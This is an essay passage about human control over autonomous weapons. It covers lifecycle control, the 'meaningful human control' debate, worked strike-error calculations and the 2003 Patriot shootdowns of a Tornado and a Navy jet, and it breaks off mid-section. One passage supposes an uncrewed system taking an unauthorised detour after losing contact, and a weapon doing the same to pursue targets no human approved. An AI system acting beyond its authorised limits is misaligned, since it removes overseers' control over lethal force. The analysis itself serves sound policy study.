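Assaad and Hepworth replace "ethical" with "regulatory" and "concerns" with "requirements" because they consider ethics too broad and subjective for a technical model. A team that follows their wording checks whether it complies with existing rules, but has less reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. That question is easiest to answer in the planning phase.

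The number of stages is not very important, and other writers divide the work differently. A framework by Verdiesen, de Sio and Dignum, described by Boardman and McNeish, arranges controls in a grid. It sorts them by whether they concern engineering, governance, or the people and organisations that use the system, and by whether they apply before, during or after deployment. The grid makes gaps easier to notice, such as when an army has good rules and good software but no way to report a loss of control.

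### Developers, commanders and operators

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, opens an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy with an imagined strike. A Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place. It predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone strikes without having received an answer and kills six noncombatants.

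In her story, the public then debates whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco considers this the wrong question, because it overlooks the people who designed the drone and the planner who authorised strikes in remote areas. The drone operates at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since it acts unless a human stops it in time, but the level does not identify who decided that silence would count as consent. By contrast, the command system in Assaad and Hepworth's example takes no further action if the commander makes no decision. In both cases, when the person at the controls does nothing, the result depends on a choice that somebody else made much earlier.

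Trabucco's later article in Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, divides control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the machine-learning technique, compile and clean the training data, and design the operator's display. Unrepresentative data can make a weapon misidentify targets systematically, which undermines the rule of distinction. The display can also influence operators, who, as Trabucco observed in her Modern War Institute essay, may react differently to a 95% probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it is not.

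Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can restrict it to a certain area, period and type of target. They also train their units and oversee updates in the field. Trabucco doesn't expect them to write code, just as nobody expects them to know the physics of a bomb, but they must understand the risks of the particular weapon. She thinks their restrictions can have more effect than a last-minute intervention.

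Only operators guide the weapon by authorising adjustments, observe what it does, and stop an engagement that is going wrong. Yet Trabucco argues in Just Security that "in some ways" they have the least control of anyone in the life cycle. They get tired, they may trust the machine too much, and it may act faster than they can follow. A poor display can also hide the machine's uncertainty from them.

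Her ranking is plausible if control means influence over the range of things a weapon might do, but less convincing if control also requires knowledge of what is in front of the weapon. Boardman and McNeish report six dimensions of control that a NATO research team identified: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Developers have time to decide and understand the system, but they don't know who will be on a given road when the weapon is used. An operator may see children on the road but have only eight seconds to react. Commanders usually know more about the area than developers do, but less about the software.

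Three groups could therefore each have partial control without anybody having enough of it. In her Modern War Institute essay, Trabucco says she is not suggesting that the stages together amount to meaningful human control.

### When nobody can intervene

The practical case for the lifecycle view is strongest where supervision fails. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a drone operator helping to defend a position against armoured personnel carriers. Because jamming often cuts the link to her drone, its software can complete the final approach without her. She selects a carrier, confirms it as the target and flies towards it. The video stops several hundred metres from the carrier, and from then on nobody can abort the attack. She learns of its success only because a teammate is watching through another drone.

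The software cannot tell friend from foe, partly because both sides use similar vehicles, so she keeps the autonomous mode off while she flies over her own troops. The agency's working group concludes that people must settle the rules of engagement and the recovery actions beforehand, because they cannot control the drone after the link fails. It calls this putting the human "before the loop".

The group also asks what the drone will do if it loses sight of the carrier. It might search for the same vehicle or for a different one, and only in the second case would it be an autonomous weapon. Programmers make that choice long before the flight, and the operator will know what the drone will do only if someone has taught her.

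Boardman and McNeish give other reasons why live supervision may be impossible: the weapon must react too fast, there are too many weapons for the available staff, or the information is too complex. In such cases, they write, control in advance may be the only feasible option. Critics can reply that leaving the weapon unused is always an option. The argument shows that advance control is necessary when supervision fails, but not that it is sufficient.

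### What a weapon can mistake for a target

Choices made early in a weapon's life determine which mistakes are possible later. According to the United Nations summary of the April 2018 talks, delegations discussed an underwater vessel, then in development, as a weapon that would lead to greater compliance with humanitarian law. The vessel carries sonar, torpedoes and a registry of ships, and it compares its sonar readings with the registry. If it identifies a civilian ship, it withholds its torpedoes or diverts them.

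The people who compile the registry decide which civilian ships the vessel can recognise. A fishing boat might get no protection if it is missing from the registry or sounds different after an engine repair. Its safety would then depend on how the designers programmed the vessel to treat unknown ships. An operator with a veto could help, but only if she had a working link and information from beyond the sonar and registry. Without that information, she would probably make the same mistake as the vessel.

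For weapons, the Hoover Institution essay recommends tracing causes back through these choices, as investigators do after an aviation crash. Crash investigators first establish whether the user or the technology failed, then search the logs for whoever gave the user too little training or was responsible for the faulty component. The essay argues that looking only at the time of use will often fail to identify who was responsible. It also mentions Human Readiness Levels, a method for checking that people are ready to use a system before its developers move on to the next stage.

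The essay uses both conceptions of autonomy. It places weapons on a spectrum from a knife, which is under full human control, to full autonomy. It also argues that an autonomous weapon is most autonomous when it is in use, and that human control increases as one looks back through its development. These claims are compatible, but "more control" means different things at different stages. For example, a minister can cancel the entire programme, which no operator can do, but cannot spare a particular truck from attack.

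The comparison with aviation also has a practical limit, because a munition normally destroys itself when it strikes. Its log survives only if the munition transmitted the data first, which jamming may prevent. Delegations in Geneva wanted to be able to establish accountability after use, and mentioned recording, auditing and explaining what a weapon did. For a munition, designers must provide for this before launch.

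### A worked strike

An invented example shows how these decisions interact. A commander sends a munition to find missile launchers in an area with 500 vehicles, 10 of which are launchers. In tests, its software detected 95% of launchers and mistook 2% of other vehicles for launchers. If it examines every vehicle and performs as it did in tests, it will select on average 9.5 launchers and 9.8 other vehicles (2% of 490). Only about 49% of its selections will be correct, because the area has 49 other vehicles for every launcher.

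The table changes one thing at a time. It assumes that an operator with a veto never stops a correct selection.

| Case | Launchers selected | Other vehicles selected | Share correct | Sharkey's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, error rate as tested | 9.5 | 9.8 | 49% | 5 |
| The commander narrows the area to 50 vehicles with the same 10 launchers | 9.5 | 0.8 | 92% | 5 |
| The error rate in the field is 6% instead of 2% | 9.5 | 29.4 | 24% | 5 |
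| An operator vetoes a quarter of the false selections | 9.5 | 7.4 | 56% | 4 |
| An operator vetoes nine in ten of the false selections | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% | 4 |

The number of wrong strikes is a product of three factors:

*wrong strikes = error rate × number of other vehicles × share of false selections that the operator misses*

Halving any one of these factors halves the number of wrong strikes. Developers have the most influence over the error rate, the commander over the number of other vehicles, and the operator over the share she misses. Each factor in the formula thus corresponds to one of Trabucco's three groups, but the factors depend on one another. For example, a commander who sends the weapon into unfamiliar terrain may also raise the error rate.

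The level of autonomy does not reflect most of this. The first three cases are all at level 5, where no human can intervene, yet the share of correct selections ranges from 24% to 92%. A level 4 weapon with a weak veto does far worse than a level 5 weapon in a narrow area. To match the effect of narrowing the area, the operator would have to catch about 92% of the false selections. The narrow area also offers some protection against a mistake in testing, because even at an error rate of 6%, about 80% of the selections there would be correct.

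But narrowing the area depends on good intelligence. If only 2 of the 50 vehicles are launchers, the share of correct selections falls from 92% to 66%. If none are, every selection is wrong. A commander who trusts a false report may make things worse while believing she has tightened her control.

No one can tell from the weapon's design or the law whether the operator will catch a quarter of the errors or nine in ten. That depends on how long she has, what she can see, how tired she is and how much she trusts the software. She might also stop correct selections. If she vetoes a quarter of all selections without being able to tell launchers from other vehicles, a quarter fewer of each will be hit, and the share of correct strikes will stay at 49%. To measure how much the veto helps, an army would have to test operators at realistic speed on selections whose correct answers it already knows.

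The example also complicates the comparison with air accidents. If the munition hits a farm truck, investigators may not find a malfunction, because the software may have performed exactly as it did in the tests. They would have to ask who accepted a search among 490 other vehicles, and whether anyone had told the commander what a 2% error rate would mean there. If the real rate was 6%, they would investigate the testers, or whoever used the weapon in conditions the testers had not covered. One wrong strike is consistent with either error rate, so the investigators would need the test records and logs from many flights.

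Even if a weapon usually selects the right targets, a strike may still be unlawful, because civilians may be standing beside a real launcher or its crew may be surrendering. It is also unclear whether 92% correct selections is good enough. Sanders points out that testers can fairly easily measure how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance, but somebody has to decide, as a matter of policy, what performance counts as legal compliance for an autonomous weapon in a particular setting.

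### Listing decisions and showing control

A critic can accept that people make many decisions over a weapon's life and still object that these decisions do not show that anyone controlled it, since every weapon has such a history. A landmine had designers, testers, buyers and a soldier who buried it. If their decisions were enough for human control, the mine would still be under human control when a child steps on it years later. The lifecycle view therefore needs some way to tell which decisions amount to control.

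The British government, in a passage that Boardman and McNeish quote, opposes systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The campaign group Article 36 objected in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that the policy omitted control over how long and over what area a weapon operates, and the need to understand target profiles and their false positives. In the worked strike, these factors move the share of correct selections between 24% and 92%. A ministry could document human involvement at every stage and still leave that share at 49%.

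Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame. That person lacks the time, understanding or ability to affect what the system does. The warning usually concerns operators, but it applies equally to earlier stages. A tester whose report nobody reads has only nominal control, as does a lawyer whom the ministry consults after signing the contract.

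Sanders sees the same danger in the Australian system. The system largely describes what a modern military already does, so officials can adopt it superficially, without adding resources or examining the problems specific to autonomy. Each office may also assume that legal compliance is someone else's job, a version of the problem of many hands.

Trabucco's Modern War Institute essay suggests an answer to the objection. She writes that control is meaningful only if it affects the system's behaviour. One can build on this with a stricter test, under which a decision counts as control over a strike if the person could have chosen differently, knew enough to see why the choice mattered, and would have changed what the weapon did by choosing differently. The commander's choice of area passes, provided the commander knew roughly how many vehicles were there and how often the software misread them.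 A national AI strategy would rarely pass, because most changes to its text would not change the strike.

A restriction set at one stage must also still apply when the weapon strikes. Sanders wants the Australian system to specify how limits from one stage bind people at the next. Suppose the testers measured the 2% error rate in open desert and approved the munition only for use there. If a unit later flies it over farmland, the testers' limit has no effect unless someone has built it into the software or written it into the targeting directive.

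The objection is therefore valid against a bare list of stages. Sanders, who supports the Australian approach, calls it a "useful scaffold" that still needs legal standards. A stricter version would require evidence that particular decisions changed the risk, and governments would find it much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

### Suppliers of general-purpose AI models

The 2018 touchpoints suit a weapon whose makers write its software specifically for it. A weapon may now include a general-purpose AI model that a company trained for many other uses. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) writes that large language models and other increasingly general-purpose systems raise legal questions, including whether automating lethal action is ever acceptable. Boardman and McNeish cite a review by Tsamados and Taddeo that finds operator supervision works poorly for the complex interactions between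 people and such models. If so, earlier decisions matter more, and people outside the armed forces and the arms industry make some of them.

Suppose the munition's software builds on such a model. The supplier's training data might affect how often the munition misidentifies a farm truck, even though the staff who chose the data had never heard of the munition. They contributed to the error, but by the test above they did not control the strike, because they could not know why their choice mattered. Their position changes if the supplier adapts the model for targeting or learns that a customer intends to. The supplier can then refuse the sale, restrict the model's use by contract, or warn the customer about known weaknesses.

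The European Defence Agency's working group notes that a drone's AI component may behave differently after an update, and that operators must adjust through training. If a new version raised the munition's error rate from 2% to 6%, the share of correct selections would fall by half although the commander had changed nothing. Someone would have to test the whole munition again before using it, not just the model, because, as Assaad and Hepworth point out, a component that works by itself can fail once engineers integrate it into a larger system.

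It is less clear who should answer for errors of this sort. The United Nations summary of the April 2018 talks records a comment that military personnel who adapt civilian technology need to be accountable for malfunctions. This is sensible, because they know what the technology will be used for and can test it for that purpose. The governments also affirmed that measures on autonomous weapons should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, and duties on suppliers of general-purpose models would affect their civilian customers too.

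But the military can test only for the mistakes it thinks of, and it may have no access to the training data. A reasonable division would hold the supplier responsible for what it discloses about the model and its updates, and the military for choosing that model and testing it on the task. Even then, investigators who traced a wrong strike to the model might not learn which choice caused the error unless the purchase contract gave them access to the supplier's records.

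## The case for human control over each attack

Careful design and firm orders can make a weapon's mistakes rarer, but someone still has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful. Supporters of attack-level control want a human to make this judgement for each attack. Their opponents think a well-informed decision before launch can be enough, even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards.

### Meaningful human control

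The campaign group Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate in 2013. The phrase generally means enough human control, by some stated standard, for force to be lawful and for someone to answer for it. Richard Moyes, who runs the group, was urging the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He said that efforts to prohibit them should focus on defining such control "over individual attacks", as Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, which criticises that demand.

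Campaigners deliberately left the standard open. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this "constructive ambiguity" helped the phrase spread, because governments that could not agree where automation ends and autonomy begins could still discuss how much control people should have. United Nations negotiators have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, tried to give the phrase some content. They start from two premises: that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. From these they derive four conditions:

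- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- Its user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable, to a known standard, for what follows.

The third condition is less strict than it seems, because Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene in place of a human, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. But they do not allow a weapon to move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and they require a separate legal judgement for each attack.

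They also want control before hostilities, through design and training, and afterwards, through accountability. Most of this is compatible with the lifecycle view, but they do not accept control elsewhere in the lifecycle as a substitute for control over each attack. On their account, a general who approves a campaign has not exercised control over the attacks within it, because the judgement belongs at the tactical level, close to the fighting.

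### Why an earlier judgement may not be enough

Roff and Moyes base the legal part of their argument on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians. They infer that the drafters expected human beings to use their judgement on each attack. The inference is reasonable, but the wording also helps their opponents, because it covers people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it.

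The practical argument is stronger, because a correct decision to attack can become outdated before the weapon strikes. Suppose a commander decides at noon to destroy a bridge because an enemy column will cross it that afternoon. By two o'clock the column has taken another road and refugees are crossing instead. The bridge still matches the weapon's target profile, but destroying it would now have little military value and would kill many more civilians. A programmer could tell the weapon to hold off if its camera detects people on the bridge. It would be much harder to program it to recognise that the bridge no longer matters, because that depends on events many kilometres away.

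Roff and Moyes also worry that armed forces could satisfy the law by defining "attack" more broadly. If a month of strikes across a province counted as one attack, one person might approve them all while being able to predict almost nothing about any particular strike. They therefore think it is not enough to say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law, because the technology may change what the law's terms mean in practice.

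However, they do not say how large an attack can be. They accept that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, but leave open how close together the objects must be and how long the attack may last. This is a serious omission because the rule applies to each attack. Legal standards often work without precise numbers, as the ban on "excessive" civilian harm does, but governments that agree to control each attack could still mean very different things by it.

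### Three functions and a default rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three functions of human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. First, control should be a fail-safe that lets a human prevent unlawful harm when the weapon goes wrong. They note that machine-learning systems can make bizarre mistakes that a person would easily detect. Second, control should provide a basis for accountability. Without human control, everyone from the commander to the programmer could claim that their role was limited or that the weapon was too complex to predict. Third, control should ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

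The arguments for these functions are independent of one another. More accurate software would weaken the case for a human fail-safe, and an army could improve accountability by assigning each launch to a named officer with the authority to refuse it. Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks a moral agent must decide who is killed. Test results can therefore settle only part of this dispute.

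Their if-then rules apply these functions to particular weapons. The default is level 1 or 2 on Sharkey's list, where a human chooses the target. States can agree on exceptions:

| Use of the weapon | Control required |
|---|---|
| Any use that no agreed exception covers | Level 1 or 2: a human chooses the target |
| A military objective that planners have already identified and mapped | Level 3: a human approves the machine's selection |
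| A target of opportunity in a simple setting, where a human has confirmed that no civilians are present | Level 3 |
| Defence of an occupied site or vehicle against incoming rockets and missiles | Level 4: a human supervises and can abort |

A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, which counts in favour of level 1 or 2. Level 5, where no human is involved after activation, is never acceptable.

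The default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, so a government cannot escape the rule by building something the treaty's drafters did not imagine. But an army with a new and harmless defensive system would also have to wait for other states to agree. The model does not satisfy every supporter of close control. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 3 for some attacks, but Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias.

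### The wider loop and the targeting process

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to the Dutch "wider loop", which places human control in the planning of an attack. They argue that this control helps little with targets of opportunity, which have not been identified at the planning stage. It also leaves the weapon's autonomy unrestrained after launch, which is especially troubling where civilians are present. If a school bus enters the area, the planners can no longer protect its passengers, even though they are still obliged to.

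People who know how armed forces choose targets reasonably reply that humans have long exercised control mainly through planning. Wood draws on Merel Ekelhof's research on control in military targeting to argue that operating procedures, limits on deployment and targeting parameters already create complex and sometimes distributed control over ordinary weapons. On this view, people who demand control at the last moment misunderstand how military decisions work.

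Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes how a fixed target is attacked in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Teams of analysts and weapons specialists compare options for days or weeks, and a senior official approves the target after consulting lawyers. The pilot then takes the bomb to the release point and confirms its release under prescribed rules. Pilots can call off the attack if they see civilians, but they are busy, under stress and perhaps under fire. If control had to come from the last person involved, that person would be the pilot, who did not choose the target and has little time to reconsider it.

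This shows that a human judgement can precede a strike by days and still count as control. But the judgement in Cummings's example concerns a particular building. When planners send a munition to search for any vehicle of a certain type, they approve a category, and the munition later identifies which objects fit that category. The ordinary targeting process therefore supports the wider loop much better for known targets than for unknown ones.

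Planning itself can also fail. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review did not catch the error. A pilot with a veto would probably not have caught it either, because the bomb was heading for the approved coordinates. A final human check is a useful fail-safe only if the person making it knows something the planners did not.

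### Limits set before launch

Wood makes the most direct case against attack-level control. He calls some versions of it a ban in disguise, because they require human involvement that a fully autonomous weapon by definition lacks. He argues that they would also rule out missile defences that few people object to, and some older area weapons if each submunition that lands counts as an attack. His objection about area weapons does not apply to Roff and Moyes, who allow several uses of force within one attack. His objection about missile defences is stronger, although Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for them if a human supervises.

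Wood's alternative is ex ante control, which is exercised in advance. He borrows a distinction from the writer Sean Welsh between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control requires people only in the policy loop. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A competent user who knows this can prevent some errors by keeping it away from farmland and building sites, or by launching it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. She can prevent others by programming it to switch off after an hour, adding a camera, requiring several sensors to agree, and loading a list of markings it must not strike.

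If she then sends the weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, it hits each vehicle because she wanted that vehicle destroyed. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". If it hits a bulldozer despite her precautions, she still had control, because she knew of the risk and chose to take it. Wood compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot see whether civilians are inside, but nobody would say he had lost control of the grenade.

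On this account, the user remains clearly responsible because the machine made no choice that she could blame it for. Wood contrasts her with an officer who approves whatever targets a decision-support system recommends. The officer is in the loop for every strike but lets the software decide for him. A person at Sharkey's level 3 might therefore exercise less control than one who launches a level 5 weapon she understands well. This is a strong objection to ranking weapons only by whether someone approves the target.

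Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's limitations, and he excludes weapons that learn in the field. His notion of control is also undemanding. On his account, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but exercises it negligently and criminally. Control in this sense does little to show that an attack is lawful. Campaigners use "meaningful control" for a standard meant to help ensure that attacks are lawful, so the two sides disagree partly about what the term means.

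Wood agrees with Roff and Moyes on more than their dispute suggests. Roff wrote in 2024, in a passage that Wood quotes, that meaningful human control is "not, and has never, been an argument for direct physical control". Wood accepts that precautions must be more extensive when launch and impact are further apart in time and space. But he denies that distance alone ever removes control, whereas Roff and Moyes think that a commander's ability to predict the outcome can shrink to almost nothing.

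Britain's Brimstone missile could search a designated area for armoured vehicles by itself, but that mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided mode so that aircrew could choose each target. This shows that a military user found limits set in advance insufficient for one kind of war, though it does not prove that such limits can never be enough.

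### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control in 2018 that does not depend on when a human acts. It has two conditions, which Wood quotes and criticises. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own moral role in it.

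If refugees arrive on a road below a loitering munition, their presence is a strong reason not to strike. The munition tracks that reason if its software recognises them and aborts. If the people around the munition also count as part of the system, an operator who sees the refugees and aborts is enough. Tracking fails if the strike goes ahead exactly as it would have on an empty road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail at tracking because the weapons could not follow the reasoning that humanitarian law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them.

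Wood replies with the example of a thermostat. Suppose he forgets that a certain temperature will make a visiting colleague ill, and sets the thermostat to it. The thermostat does not respond to the colleague's condition, but Wood still controls it and is at fault for forgetting. He adds that the law imposes duties on the people who use weapons and does not require the weapons themselves to track reasons. He is right about the law, but a defender of tracking could say that the thermostat is harmless only because its owner can normally turn it up when the colleague starts to shiver. If Wood had locked the setting and left the building, it would be natural to say that nobody was controlling the temperature in the way that mattered.

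Tracing is less strict. It requires one or more people with the right understanding, but they need not be at the controls, so a designer can qualify. For example, a munition's behaviour can be traced to an engineer who wrote its target profile, knows that it confuses two types of truck, and understands that others may blame her for the result, even if she has never seen the battlefield. This gives the lifecycle view another way to decide which early contributors count.

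The condition can fail when the engineer knows how the software errs, the commander knows that civilians use the road, and neither tells the other. Then nobody understands what the munition is likely to do there. It can also fail over time, if the engineer leaves and a later update changes how the software errs. With an opaque machine-learning model, perhaps nobody ever understood what the munition was likely to do.

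Tracing is not sufficient by itself. It helps to find someone to answer for a strike, but tracking is also needed to address whether the strike should have happened. A soldier who lays a mine may know exactly how it works and that people will blame him if a child steps on it. The mine then passes the tracing test, but it fails the tracking test because it responds only to weight, not to anything that matters morally.

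### Certification in place of control

Cummings would replace meaningful human control with meaningful human certification. Her main reason is that people perform badly in the situations where campaigners most want them to decide. In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation found that 130 human errors had contributed. People under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information, and even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

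Cummings proposes two layers of certification. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Engineers and buyers certify through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than humans in similar circumstances. She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. For moving or unexpected ones, she judged in 2019 that computer vision was far too unreliable. But if testing one day showed that a weapon was better than humans at this, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

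Her Tomahawk example is a weaker challenge to attack-level control than it seems. A human chose the building, so the missile does not select its target as the ICRC and the US Department of Defense use the term. The hypothetical weapon that identifies moving targets better than people do is a stronger challenge. Anyone who values human control only as a fail-safe should be willing to give it up for such a weapon, at least if the test results are trustworthy.

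But Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something. Test results are also averages, so a weapon might make half as many mistakes as human crews across a thousand trials and still fire on a group of children whom any pilot would have recognised. Legality depends on the harm expected from a particular attack in a particular place, which the person who signed the certificate cannot know. Certification would do more for accountability, especially as Cummings also wants to end the indemnity that protects American weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. But it would not satisfy those who think that a moral agent must make the decision.

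### Command and advance directives

Some writers would have humans make the judgement in advance instead of in real time. Some systems are too fast or too numerous for live supervision, and the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adds that others act so slowly that their supervisors stop paying attention. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

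A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would rehearse scenarios in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until people could follow each decision. The directive would then state what the system can do, the conditions and missions for which it is approved, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep. The directive would be much better than a bare launch order, because an investigator could compare what the commander authorised with what happened. Commanders who received misleading or incomplete information would not have made a free decision, and so could not be morally responsible for the result.

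Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have little connection to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely cover what actually happens. She replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to functions they are able to plan for, and that the system will not change its mind. The second point is also a drawback, since a subordinate who changes his mind on seeing children is doing what the law requires. The medical case also differs because patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas people living in a target area have not agreed to any risk.

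In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, a military philosophy in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and lets subordinates work out the method. In their view, continuous human control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and breaks down when an enemy jams the communications link. Accountability would come from the rules and norms of the whole human-machine team.

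In their example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards. This is sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon acting in the same way might pursue a target beyond the authorised area because its radio had failed, and no human would have approved that attack. Devitt's directive would be safer here, because it is meant to fix the system's limits before deployment.

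### A ship at a pier and a truck in a town

Most of these writers accept that a human judgement can come before the strike it authorises. They disagree about how far apart the two may be in time and space, and how much circumstances may change in between.

In one case, a commander launches a munition that will strike any frigate of a certain class at an isolated naval pier, where she knows an enemy frigate is moored. In the other, she launches the same kind of munition to find a truck carrying a rocket launcher through a town. Both munitions may spend up to two hours travelling or searching, and nobody can recall them.

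Suppose that something relevant to the legality of the strike changes once every 200 hours on average at the pier, and once every ten minutes around the truck. If the changes occur at random, the chance that the commander's judgement is out of date is:

*chance of a change = 1 − e^(−time since the judgement ÷ average time between changes)*

After two hours, the risk is about 1% at the pier and almost 100% in the town. Keeping it at 1% in the town would require a judgement no more than about six seconds old. That would rule out most planning and leave an operator little time to think.

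If better software let the munition recognise nine in ten of the relevant changes and abort, the judgement could be about a minute old before the risk reached the same 1%. But over a two-hour search, there would still be a 70% chance that the munition had missed a change. A larger search area makes the problem worse, because the commander can learn a lot about one pier but very little about every street the truck might use.

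The positions in this debate are closer on the ship than on the truck:

| Position | Frigate at the pier | Truck in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | One judgement can cover the strike while the information is still relevant | A judgement made two hours earlier predicts too little |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A human approves the selection (level 3) | A human chooses the target (level 1 or 2) |
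| Wood | Limits on place and time can be enough | Acceptable only if limits can keep the risk to civilians low, which is doubtful here |
| Cummings | Humans certify the target and the weapon | Only if tests show that the weapon does better than humans |
| Devitt | A directive can describe the likely situations | A directive would have to anticipate far more, as in medicine |

At the pier, requiring a second human approval just before impact would reduce a risk that is already small. The approval would matter more if the commander's information might be wrong from the start, as it was in Belgrade, but only if the person approving had a separate source. The argument from moral agency adds little here, because a moral agent has already decided to attack this ship and its crew. The argument is much stronger in the town, where the commander has chosen only a kind of vehicle. If the munition mistakes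 a delivery van for the launcher, no human has considered whether to kill the driver.

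## How much control people have at the console and before deployment

Some people want a human to approve each attack, while others look for control earlier, in the work of designers and testers. Each group assumes that the human involvement it favors makes a difference. Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq tested both assumptions.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, its computer classifies them, and the crew sees the results as symbols on a screen. On the night of 22 March 2003, one crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. Their equipment sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile destroyed a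 British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen.

The inquiry summary in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) suggests that the crew knew very little beyond what the system showed them. The aircraft was flying in the dark at a height of more than five kilometres. The missing reply may have seemed to confirm the symbol, but the computer already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

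The board of inquiry concluded that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It listed eight contributory factors, most of which resulted from decisions other people had made before the Tornado took off.

| Earlier choice or fault | What the board concluded |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | The criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat |
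| The army trained crews to fire early and trust the system | If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed |
| The battery deployed without its full communications equipment | With a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| The Tornado's identification equipment could lose power without a cockpit warning | A coded reply would have prevented the attack, and the airmen did not know theirs had failed |
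| Planners set return routes without considering where the Patriots were | The Tornado might have taken a different route |

US Central Command's inquiry agreed that the crew had acted within the rules, in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

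This was a human decision about one particular target, which is what attack-level control requires. The crew could have held their fire, which would probably have saved the Tornado. But they had almost no information they could use to question the symbol, and their training discouraged them from trying. The case is also a problem for the lifecycle view. The people who wrote the classification criteria greatly influenced the outcome, but they wrote them for threats in general, not for friendly jets descending towards a Kuwaiti air base.

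### The Navy jet

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile.

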